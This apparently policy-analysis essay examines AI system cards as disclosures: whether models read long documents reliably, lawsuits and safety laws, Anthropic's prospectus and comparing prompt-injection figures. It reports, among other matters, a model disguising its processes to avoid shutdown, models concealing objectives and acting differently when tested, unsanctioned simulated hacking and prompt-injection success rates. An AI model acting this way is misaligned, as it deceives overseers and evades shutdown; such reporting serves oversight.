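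The share price is a sensible measure of whether a summary captures what investors noticed, but a poor measure of whether it includes what they overlooked. A summary omitting the changes that *Lazy Prices* found investors had missed would still have matched the market's immediate reaction. In a system card, the sentence readers overlook may be the most important one.

### Finding a fact without using it

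In the August draft of *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested what happens to a single fact in a long document. They distinguish between the ability to find a fact when asked about it and the ability to take it into account when making a judgement.

They wrote a risk disclosure for each of 12 American companies, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaking. They checked that it was consistent with the rest of the company's annual report and placed it in a shortened version. For comparison, they replaced the paragraph with each of five neutral ones of the same length. The influence of the disclosure was the difference it made to the model's judgement:

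influence = judgement with the disclosure − average judgement with the neutral paragraphs

Liu and Liu then surrounded this material with accounting and legal prose that had nothing to do with the company. The full document ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The facts about the company stayed the same, so a sensible analyst should have given the disclosure the same weight every time. In separate runs, they asked the model directly what the document said about the risk.

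Their main test used a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and measured how much the disclosure raised the probability that the model would recommend selling the shares. They asked Alibaba's larger commercial model for the probability that the company that issued the shares would default within a year.

| Document length in tokens | Small model: rise in probability of "sell" (percentage points) | Commercial model: rise in stated probability of default (percentage points) |
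|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 6.06 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 3.79 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.59 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 3.15 |

The small model could state the disclosed facts for all 12 companies at every document length. But in documents of 32,000 tokens or more, the disclosure affected its recommendation no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. The model could still distinguish worse news from better news most of the time, but changing a risk from its mildest to its most severe version shifted its judgement less than a fifth as much in the longest document as in the shortest.

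The evidence on stronger models is less clear. The commercial model's response roughly halved, but with only 12 companies the drop was not statistically significant. At full length, its response was still above zero, though no larger than some of its responses to irrelevant insertions. The largest open model kept a clear response at every length. Liu and Liu conclude that better models postpone the problem without eliminating it. That fits their results, but they tested no models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the results don't establish it for today's best systems.

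They also tested real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports, all published after the models' training data ended. This time they replaced the company's own disclosure with neutral text. In an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens, the real passage moved the largest open model's judgement by 3.7 percentage points on average, although the margin of error just included zero. For the 16 passages that were clearly bad news, the effect was 4.2 points and statistically distinguishable from zero. In the complete report the effect was zero, even though the model answered direct questions about the passage correctly in all 20 cases.

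This part of the study was exploratory, and its result has another possible explanation. A full annual report contains other facts about the company, some of which may make the risk less important, so a human analyst might also react less after reading all of it. The 12-company experiment rules this out because it added only unrelated text. The two tests together are therefore stronger evidence than either alone.

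### Why asking the right question helps

Liu and Liu could examine the internals of some of the models because those models were open. The disclosure left an equally clear trace at the point where the small model read it, however long the document was. The model's weakness was in carrying that information forward to the decision, which it did partly by looking back at the text and partly through a compressed running record of what it had read. When Liu and Liu replaced that record with one from a document without the disclosure, about two-thirds of the disclosure's influence disappeared, even though the model could still look back at the words.

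Giving the model more time to reason did not help. A common shortcut, in which software splits a document into pieces and summarises each before the model decides, made things worse. The summaries left out the disclosure, so it lost its influence even in the shortest document. Repeating the disclosure word for word just before the decision had little effect. Placing a short, structured restatement of the relevant facts immediately before the question did help. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the disclosure's influence to 8.5 percentage points, more than it had in the short document without any of these changes.

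A company choosing a model for customer service could apply this to a system card by having a language model list what the card reports about hijacking attacks before asking it for a recommendation. But someone has to know to ask about hijacking. The retrieval questions in the experiment named the risk, so the models never had to work out what to ask. Few customers would have thought to ask whether Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers about AI development.

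The commercial model also gave the target disclosure less weight when the researchers filled the document with other companies' risk disclosures instead of unrelated text, and at 8,000 tokens the effect reversed. The small model showed no such difference between the two kinds of filler. System cards describe many similar risks, so if stronger models do have this weakness, overwarning could mislead them much as it misleads a doctor facing 70 side effects.

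A reader who sees a model quote the right sentence from page 52 will naturally assume that its advice takes the sentence into account, and may not notice when it doesn't. Liu and Liu cite an experiment in which using an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information more than it improved their judgement.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies can adapt what they write once they know software reads it. Cao and colleagues used the SEC's server logs to identify automated readers, such as a single address that requested many companies' filings in one day. Companies that could expect more of these readers made their filings easier for software to process, for instance by separating tables clearly from text.

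Companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and many investors' programs adopted it. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers cut their use of words on that list relative to negative words on an older general list. Better news would have reduced both, so the difference suggests that these companies were writing for the programs.

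Swapping words is a crude way to influence a modern language model, which can recognise bad news in many forms. An AI company can do this more effectively by running a draft card through its own and its rivals' models, checking which findings appear in the summaries, and revising the text. The revisions could make the card clearer or hide an awkward result better. In Anthropic's case, many customers would also be asking Claude to assess a document written by Claude's own developer.

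Anthropic's August risk report includes about two pages of Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may contain useful criticism, but a model's opinion of its own developer's argument is weak evidence of how reliably the model reads. CAISS and METR reviewed safety documents in detail, but they did not set out to test language models as readers. Kim and his colleagues tested them on corporate disclosures, as did Liu and Liu.

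How far their results apply to system cards is uncertain. The Fable 5 card has about 129,000 tokens, by the usual estimate of four characters per token, which is almost exactly the length of the longest document in Liu and Liu's experiment. But a card contains many charts and technical terms, and whether to deploy a model is a vaguer question than whether to sell a share. The redaction test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could remove the sentence about chain-of-thought supervision from the Fable 5 card, ask several models how far to trust Anthropic's monitoring, and compare their answers with those based on the full text.

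## Whether system cards protect their publishers in court

Lawyers have a stronger financial reason to read system cards closely than most reviewers do, because a lawyer who finds a damaging test result may earn a share of the damages. Lawsuits can therefore fund close reading that few other people would pay for. Critics of disclosure worry more that a long document will protect the company that wrote it.

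A company could argue in court that its system card warned people about a danger. People suing the company could use the same card to prove that it knew about the danger. A false or misleading statement in the card could also break the law. How courts will treat system cards is unsettled, but at least one family has already used a card as evidence against the company that published it.

### The GPT-5 card in the Raine lawsuit

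Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a note. Their claims against OpenAI include defective design, failure to warn, unfair competition and wrongful death.

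Part of the Raines' case comes from the system card for a later model, GPT-5, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025 and which included results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when tested with a single harmful message, but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely on single messages, and so created "the illusion of perfect safety scores".

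The two scores are good evidence that the single-message test was too easy. The second test may also have used harder requests, so longer conversations may not explain the whole drop. The scores are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, because the card came out almost four months after his death.

On 26 August, the day the family first sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The Raines treat this as an admission of a flaw that OpenAI had been hiding. But OpenAI had published the 73.5 percent figure 19 days earlier. That makes it harder to argue that the company was still hiding the problem in August, though it doesn't rule out that OpenAI hid it before Adam died.

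The Raines also compare versions of OpenAI's public rules for its models, which a lawyer with a client has reason to do. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the model to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024 it replaced them with the Model Spec, under which the model should offer support and crisis resources but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

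Other families have made similar claims. Fortune (2025) describes seven suits filed that November, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that lawyers for Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter died, counted at least 18 related cases consolidated in California state court. Carrier's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project call GPT-4o an "inadequately tested, dangerous product".

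eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that OpenAI responded publicly to the suit by saying the version the teenager had used was no longer available. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company has withdrawn, so the system card may be one of the few public records of how the model behaved.

### Why a card is a weak warning to consumers

OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raine suit relied instead on its terms of use. The company denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had broken those terms, which require minors to have a parent's consent, forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

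A system card would be a weaker defence than terms of service. Users at least click to accept the terms, even if they don't read them, but most never see the card. A manufacturer normally has to warn people in a way that is likely to reach them. A drug company can meet this duty by warning the doctor, but teenagers use ChatGPT directly. A warning also doesn't usually excuse a dangerous design if the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer.

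A system card could protect a developer better against claims by business customers. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a model whose card reports how often hijacking attacks succeed. If an attacker hijacks the assistant and the bank sues, the developer can say that it gave the bank the figures and that the bank had staff who could understand them. California law also lets some suppliers rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass warnings to the people who use the product. A developer might invoke that rule if one of the bank's customers sued.

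In the best-known early ruling on chatbot harm, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, and the May 2025 ruling did not depend on a system card. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

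### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general can sue over misleading statements without proving that a product caused a particular death. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the suit includes ten consumer-protection counts and seeks to hold Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Calvert expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a model, whether or not Florida wins.

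In September Florida asked the court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' servers (Sutton 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The attorney general also says that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). That is the attorney general's description, but it shows how a state can use a company's frankness about its problems to argue for restricting it.

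Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

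OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). These cases are at an early stage, and the states still have to prove their allegations.

Disclosing many of its models' weaknesses in system cards would probably not help OpenAI much in court if its advertising gave ordinary customers a different impression. The FTC has held since 1983 that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, and many states follow its approach. An accurate result on page 180 of a system card could even hurt the company's case by showing that it knew its advertising was wrong.

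A company can easily publish two documents that don't match. Anthropic described a hidden safeguard in Fable 5's system card but omitted it from the launch announcement. A lawyer could compare the two documents even if nobody intended the mismatch.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC may be making that kind of comparison. It sent demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI on the day the eight states sued, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises her account, most of which comes from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each demand is more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to send demands to other AI organisations and make executives testify.

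Such a demand helps the FTC gather evidence and does not accuse a company of breaking the law. But asking for incident records along with marketing materials makes sense if the agency wants to know whether the companies described their products honestly. It could treat a broken promise about safety testing as deception, as it does with broken promises in privacy policies.

The FTC can also compel a company to hand over evidence, whereas METR reads Anthropic's unpublished evidence with Anthropic's permission. A company that refuses a valid FTC demand can end up in court. Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation came amid scrutiny of incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. Outsiders cannot find such omissions by reading system cards more carefully.

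### Laws that require safety documents

Consumer-protection law applies to what companies choose to say. Newer laws also require AI developers to publish or file safety information.

| Rule | What large developers must publish or file | In force in December 2026? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Report serious incidents and risks from internal use to the state. | Yes, since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
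| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. | No, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice | File a detailed safety report on each of the riskiest models with the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where needed. | Yes, but signing is voluntary. The AI Act behind it is binding, and fines became possible in August 2026. | Under the Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

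In California, a developer can meet the publication duty by putting the required information in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

California's SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so users cannot sue under it. New York will also be able to penalise developers for false statements, and the EU can fine a company that gives regulators incorrect or misleading information.

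Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls SB 53 far weaker than an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53's penalties are small for the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

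SB 53's ban on false statements is also narrow. It concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and would not normally cover a misleading claim about how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. Anthropic similarly covers risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in its Frontier Compliance Framework and assesses child safety separately. Claims about everyday harms therefore still depend mainly on consumer-protection and product liability law, where the sums can be much larger. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

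### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic also describes its risks in a document that shareholders can sue over, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The statement, filed on 26 October, contains the draft prospectus for the company's first public sale of shares. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's would take nearly five hours to read, almost as long as the whole Fable 5 system card.

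Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes warnings that few other companies would need. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

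These warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with those in Anthropic's other safety documents. The prospectus covers what misaligned models could do inside the company in one sentence. An earlier Anthropic risk report, focused on Claude Opus 4.6, has separate sections on eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm, and several match parts of that sentence.

| Wording in the prospectus | Related sections of the risk report |
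|---|---|
| "could undermine that work" (research, including safety research) | Deliberately poor work on safety research; targeted sabotage of it |
| "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems" | Hidden weaknesses in code that help future misaligned models |
| "or into the training of future models" | Poisoned training data |
| "models operating outside of our intended controls" | A model copying itself out of the company; a model running inside it without permission |

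The risk report devotes a page or two to most of these dangers and discusses how likely they are. Anthropic's August report rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, while the passages Nolan quotes describe only what could happen. An investor who read only the prospectus would learn less about the danger, although the two documents don't contradict each other.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. The State of AI, a commentary site, views the filing more favorably. It argues that talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas the company can be liable for what it writes in a prospectus.

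Liability for a prospectus mostly punishes leaving risks out. Shareholders can sue if a prospectus omits an important danger, but they have little to sue over if a warning never comes true. The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing therefore show that its lawyers considered these dangers worth mentioning, but reveal little about how likely the company thinks they are. The filing also warns that Anthropic's stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

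The safe harbour for forecasts does not cover a first public offering, so Anthropic would have to rely on the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Like Facebook, it could also be accused of describing something as possible when it had already happened. The Fable 5 card reports that copies of Mythos 5 disguised their own processes to avoid being shut down. A shareholder could argue from this that some models had already operated outside Anthropic's controls.

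A system card might protect its publisher against a shareholder's fraud claim over an incident the card described. Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed the incident months earlier and misled nobody. Once its shares are trading, it could add that the share price already reflected the information. American courts accept this argument in some fraud cases, but only if the truth reached the market clearly enough to counter the misleading statement. A company that relied on one passage in a 319-page card might have trouble proving that. The shareholder could cite *Lazy Prices*, which found that prices can take months to reflect changes in long documents.

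### How liability might change the cards

Lawsuits like the Raines' give companies a reason to publish fewer precise numbers. A score of 73.5 percent is easier to use in court than a statement that performance varies in longer conversations. OpenAI might have avoided this argument by leaving GPT-4o's results out of the GPT-5 card.

However, keeping quiet does not make a company safe from lawsuits. If it has run a test, people suing it can usually demand the result during the case. If it hasn't, they can argue that it should have, as the Raines do about testing GPT-4o on longer conversations. Keeping quiet helps the company mainly by making it harder for people to discover that they have a case.

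OpenAI kept publishing results on self-harm after the Raines sued. In October 2025, two months after the suit, it added new results to the GPT-5 card in an addendum on sensitive conversations. It was under heavy public pressure to show improvement, so this doesn't show what a company with worse results and less public attention would do.

Liability for false statements should make companies check their facts, and the errors in Anthropic's earlier cards suggest that more checking would help. But companies can also avoid false statements by being vague. SB 53 reduces this incentive by protecting honest and reasonable mistakes. The penalty for breaking a published framework increases it, because companies can lower their risk of a violation by promising less, as has happened with privacy policies.

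Anthropic's prospectus is the best available example of how strong liability affects writing about AI risk. It discusses risk in general at greater length than the company's risk report, which carries less liability, but it is vaguer about misalignment. Some of the difference arises because investors also need to know about competitors and lawsuits. But annual reports and drug labels grew in much the same way, so if shareholders and users could sue over system cards as easily as over a prospectus, the cards would probably become longer and more guarded, though they might also contain fewer outright mistakes.

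## What made disclosure work, and which of those conditions AI meets

Liability gives a company a reason to write accurately, but an accurate document has an effect only if someone can act on it. The older fields suggest eight conditions that help a disclosure change what readers or disclosers do. The table compares the fields on each condition and gives the results in the last row.

| Condition | Privacy notices | Securities filings | Drug labels | Restaurant grades | Toxic release reports |
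|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader with a decision to make | Yes, but most people just want to get past the notice | Yes, whether to buy or sell | Yes, what to prescribe | Yes, where to eat | Few, mainly investors |
| A real alternative | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Yes | Rarely for neighbours |
| Comparable measures | Rarely | Good for accounts, poor for prose | Standard format, few comparisons between drugs | Yes, until almost everyone gets an A | Pounds, which ignore toxicity |
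| Information at the moment of choice | Yes, but easy to skip | Yes, through the price | Usually through a drug database | Yes, in the window | No |
| Intermediaries paid to read | Few | Analysts and funds | Doctors and database editors | Hardly needed | Journalists and campaigners |
| Outside verification | Little | Auditors check the accounts | The FDA has the trial data | Inspectors set the grade | Little |
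| A penalty for falsehood | FTC action | Lawsuits and SEC action | Lawsuits and FDA action | Hardly needed, since owners don't write the grade | Fines |
| A response the discloser feels | Weak | Share price | Lawsuits and lost prescriptions | Lost customers | Bad publicity and share price |
| Result | Little change in what people choose | Prices reflect much of the information, sometimes months late | Doctors get the facts, often second-hand, and strong warnings can overshoot | Higher scores, no proven fall in illness | Some real cuts, of unknown size |

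No field clearly meets all eight conditions, and five fields are too few to show how much each condition matters. Experiments give firmer evidence for a few of the conditions. For example, online shoppers paid more for privacy when a privacy rating appeared beside each price, and the amount they paid also depended on when the rating appeared.

Meeting one condition can also make up for missing another. Toxic release reports miss several, because neighbours cannot easily move and nobody consults the inventory before buying anything, yet some companies cut their releases to avoid bad publicity. In the stock market, people who never open a filing can rely on the share price instead of comparing companies themselves. The hardest condition to do without seems to be a response that the discloser feels. Customers almost never punish a firm for its privacy notice, and privacy notices have changed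 behaviour least.

### Users, deployers and officials

A system card has at least three kinds of reader, and they differ on almost every condition.

| Condition | Ordinary user | Deployer | Government or safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision to make | Which chatbot to use and how far to trust it | Which model to build on and what access to give it | What to regulate, investigate or warn about |
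| A real alternative | Yes, though rivals share many weaknesses | Yes, at the cost of rebuilding and retesting | Not a choice between products |
| Comparable measures | Almost none | Mostly between models from one company | Better, when one institute tests several models |
| Information at the moment of choice | Rarely | Yes, if staff look for it | Sometimes before release |
| Intermediaries paid to read | Journalists and a few commentators | Analyst firms and security companies | Many do the reading themselves |
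| Outside verification | Depends on others | Can run its own tests | Own tests, or access with the company's consent |
| A penalty for falsehood | Consumer-protection law | Contracts and laws on misrepresentation | State and EU safety laws |
| A response the discloser feels | Weak, unless many people complain at once | Strong from a large customer | Depends on legal powers |

Even for an ordinary user, finding and comparing the relevant results is a bigger obstacle than length. A parent choosing a chatbot for a 14-year-old needs only about two pages of the GPT-6 Astra card, where OpenAI covers responses to users under 18. But the parent would have to know that those pages exist, find a similar test in a competitor's card, and work out whether the two results mean the same thing. A figure on the sign-up screen would be more useful, provided every company measured it the same way.

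A deployer meets most of the conditions. It has staff who can read a technical chapter, it can try a model before committing to it, and the developer loses a lot of revenue when a large one leaves. Business customers may already influence what developers publish. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other universities, rates developers on how much they disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored around five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models, such as data and computing power. Their customers may have demanded this information, but these companies may also have had less to hide.

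Deployers can get help reading system cards too. The analyst firm Futurum Group interprets the model's system card for business buyers in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. It reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that Astra triggered roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a change in the opposite direction. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises that the institute ran before Astra's release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding and hacking exercises test different things. But a security company that knew only about the coding tasks would think too well of the model.

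### What cards omit and what they measure differently

A long card can still leave out a great deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40.7. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36, although Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models was already 120 pages long.

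Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many evaluations, but often described the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not judge how much the overlap had inflated the scores.

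The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

All five companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from an excellent one. Restaurants that clean just enough to get an A have much the same incentive.

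Comparing what companies do disclose is also hard. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information about usage appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52 and training under 38.

Most of the cards in that sample come from Hugging Face, so the count probably exaggerates the differences between cards from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A language model can also match sections with similar content but different names, such as "intended use" and "how to use". Differences between tests are harder to handle because no software can convert a score on one test into a score on another.

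Mamirov and colleagues also had language models rate the documentation of 50 models for completeness, for less than $3 in total. Each model could earn up to 4 points for information on deceptive behaviour, and together the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points. The ratings measure whether information is present and specific, not whether it is true.

Even transparency scores disagree. xAI scored about 80 percent on the Atlas but 14 out of 100 on the Index. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45 percent of the Atlas score, while about a third of the Index's indicators concern the resources used to build a model. The two projects also assessed different versions of xAI's model, Grok. A journalist could describe xAI as one of the most open developers or one of the most secretive, depending on which score they cited.

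### A deployer compares two models

Suppose a travel company wants an AI assistant to read customers' emails and change their bookings. The company's main worry is prompt injection, such as an email with hidden instructions to send the attacker other customers' details. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the real example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything.

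To choose between OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company doesn't need to read either model's card in full. In the PDF of the card for GPT-6 Astra, which is in the same family as Sol, the section on prompt injection starts on page 15 and the next chapter starts on page 17.

On 7 October OpenAI reported robustness scores for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99 percent against direct attacks, which come from the person using the model, and 97.13 percent against indirect ones, which come through outside content such as emails. If these scores give the share of attacks that failed, the success rates are:

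direct: 100 − 99.99 = 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000

indirect: 100 − 97.13 = 2.87 percent, or about 1 in 35

The travel company needs the indirect figure, which is 287 times as high as the direct one.

Anthropic reports in the executive summary for Fable 5 that the underlying model achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company, but the summary doesn't give the score. The travel company can learn little from a record on one test in June about how Fable 5 compares with a model that scored 97.13 percent on another test in October.

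Anthropic's cards can be far more detailed in later chapters. The technology site VentureBeat picked out these results from the 212-page card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
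| Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Someone who compared OpenAI's 2.87 percent with the 17.8 percent would conclude that GPT-6 Sol was about six times as resistant as Opus 4.6. Sol looks less resistant when compared with the coding result, and neither setting is an email assistant.

The travel company also cannot calculate what a persistent attacker could do. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, eight attempts would be enough to reach the higher figure:

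1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 ≈ 79 percent

In the actual test it took 200 attempts. Attacks evidently failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. So even if OpenAI's 2.87 percent describes single attempts, it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with 200.

A model can also score well on safety but often fail to answer. In a test by Reco, a security company, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1 percent. This is one vendor's test, but a travel company would want to know whether customers with ordinary questions might get no answer.

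The travel company can't tell from these figures which model is safer for its purpose, but it can see what to test: attacks through outside content, repeated attempts, safeguards on and off, and harmless emails that should get a reply. It would learn more by sending the same few hundred emails to both models than by reading either card.

### Rules that ask for the wrong facts

A law could require comparable figures, but AI disclosure laws have had trouble specifying what information is needed. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data. Ho, who led the restaurant studies, is a coauthor. The paper identifies three gaps between what such laws are supposed to achieve and what they achieve, all of which also matter for system cards.

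The specification gap arises when a law requires facts that cannot serve its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal data needs a way to look up that data, but California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires only a general description of the datasets. California's SB 53 requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, which won't help the travel company choose an email assistant. A rule written for deployers would have to specify the kind of attack, the setting and the number of attempts.

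Someone must also check the disclosures, and often nobody does. Shen and colleagues call this the enforcement gap and illustrate it with nutrition labels, the usual model for proposals to label AI. In random samples from 1994, the FDA found that the labels on 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the agriculture department later abandoned random sampling. Training data is even harder to check from outside. An outsider can repeat a system card's test on a released model if the developer publishes the method, but usually cannot test a version without safeguards.

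Weak penalties can make it cheaper not to disclose. Breaking California's training-data law can cost a developer up to $2,500 per violation, while admitting it used copyrighted books could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit.

The impact gap remains even if a disclosure is relevant and true. Customers can't avoid a practice that every developer shares, such as training on as much of the internet as possible. Companies may also respond in ways that lawmakers did not want. After the US began requiring companies to disclose sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because over-reporting sesame was less risky than leaving it out. Shen and colleagues recommend giving each disclosure a clear aim and a standard format, putting one well-funded agency in charge, and designing the rules to serve intermediaries who can analyse the results.

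### Where the older fields are a poor guide

A diner who ignores a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window mostly risks their own health, but the worst harms from AI could fall on people who never chose a model, such as the victims of a weapon that a model helped someone build. Customers may prefer the riskier model, since safeguards get in the way of harmless work, as many biologists found with Fable 5. Telling customers more about a model therefore won't necessarily lead them to choose one that is safer for other people. Toxic release reports are the closest parallel, and they worked mainly through publicity and investors.

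AI also has no equivalent of the share price that protects investors who never read a filing. If an expert finds a flaw on page 200 of a card, other users benefit only if the developer fixes it or someone warns them. Insurance premiums could play a similar role for deployers, because an insurer that read the cards could charge more to cover riskier models. But premiums would reflect only the harms insurers expect to pay for.

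Test results for AI models go out of date quickly. A drug stays the same molecule for as long as it is sold, so doctors can keep learning about it for decades. Anthropic, by contrast, released two newer versions within five months of releasing Fable 5, and GPT-6 Sol had a successor by mid-November. Transparency scores go out of date too. The 2025 Index covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, and newer models have since replaced them. But fast replacement also lets a developer fix a problem in the next version within months.

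One difference is that an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers built that software on purpose, but an AI model could learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra show.

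A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, which would make it look safer than it is. But in a simulated hacking exercise, a model that realises the target isn't real might attack more freely than it would against a real company. A reader therefore can't correct for this by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

### Short labels, layered cards and shorter cards

Labels work best when every reader cares about the same outcome, such as heart attacks in a drug facts box. A general-purpose model has no such single outcome. A label for Opus 4.6 could truthfully give its vulnerability to prompt injection as 0 percent or 78.6 percent, depending on the setting. Letter grades would also tempt developers to push a model just over a threshold. Some app privacy labels don't match what the apps do, which suggests that somebody would have to check labels for AI models.

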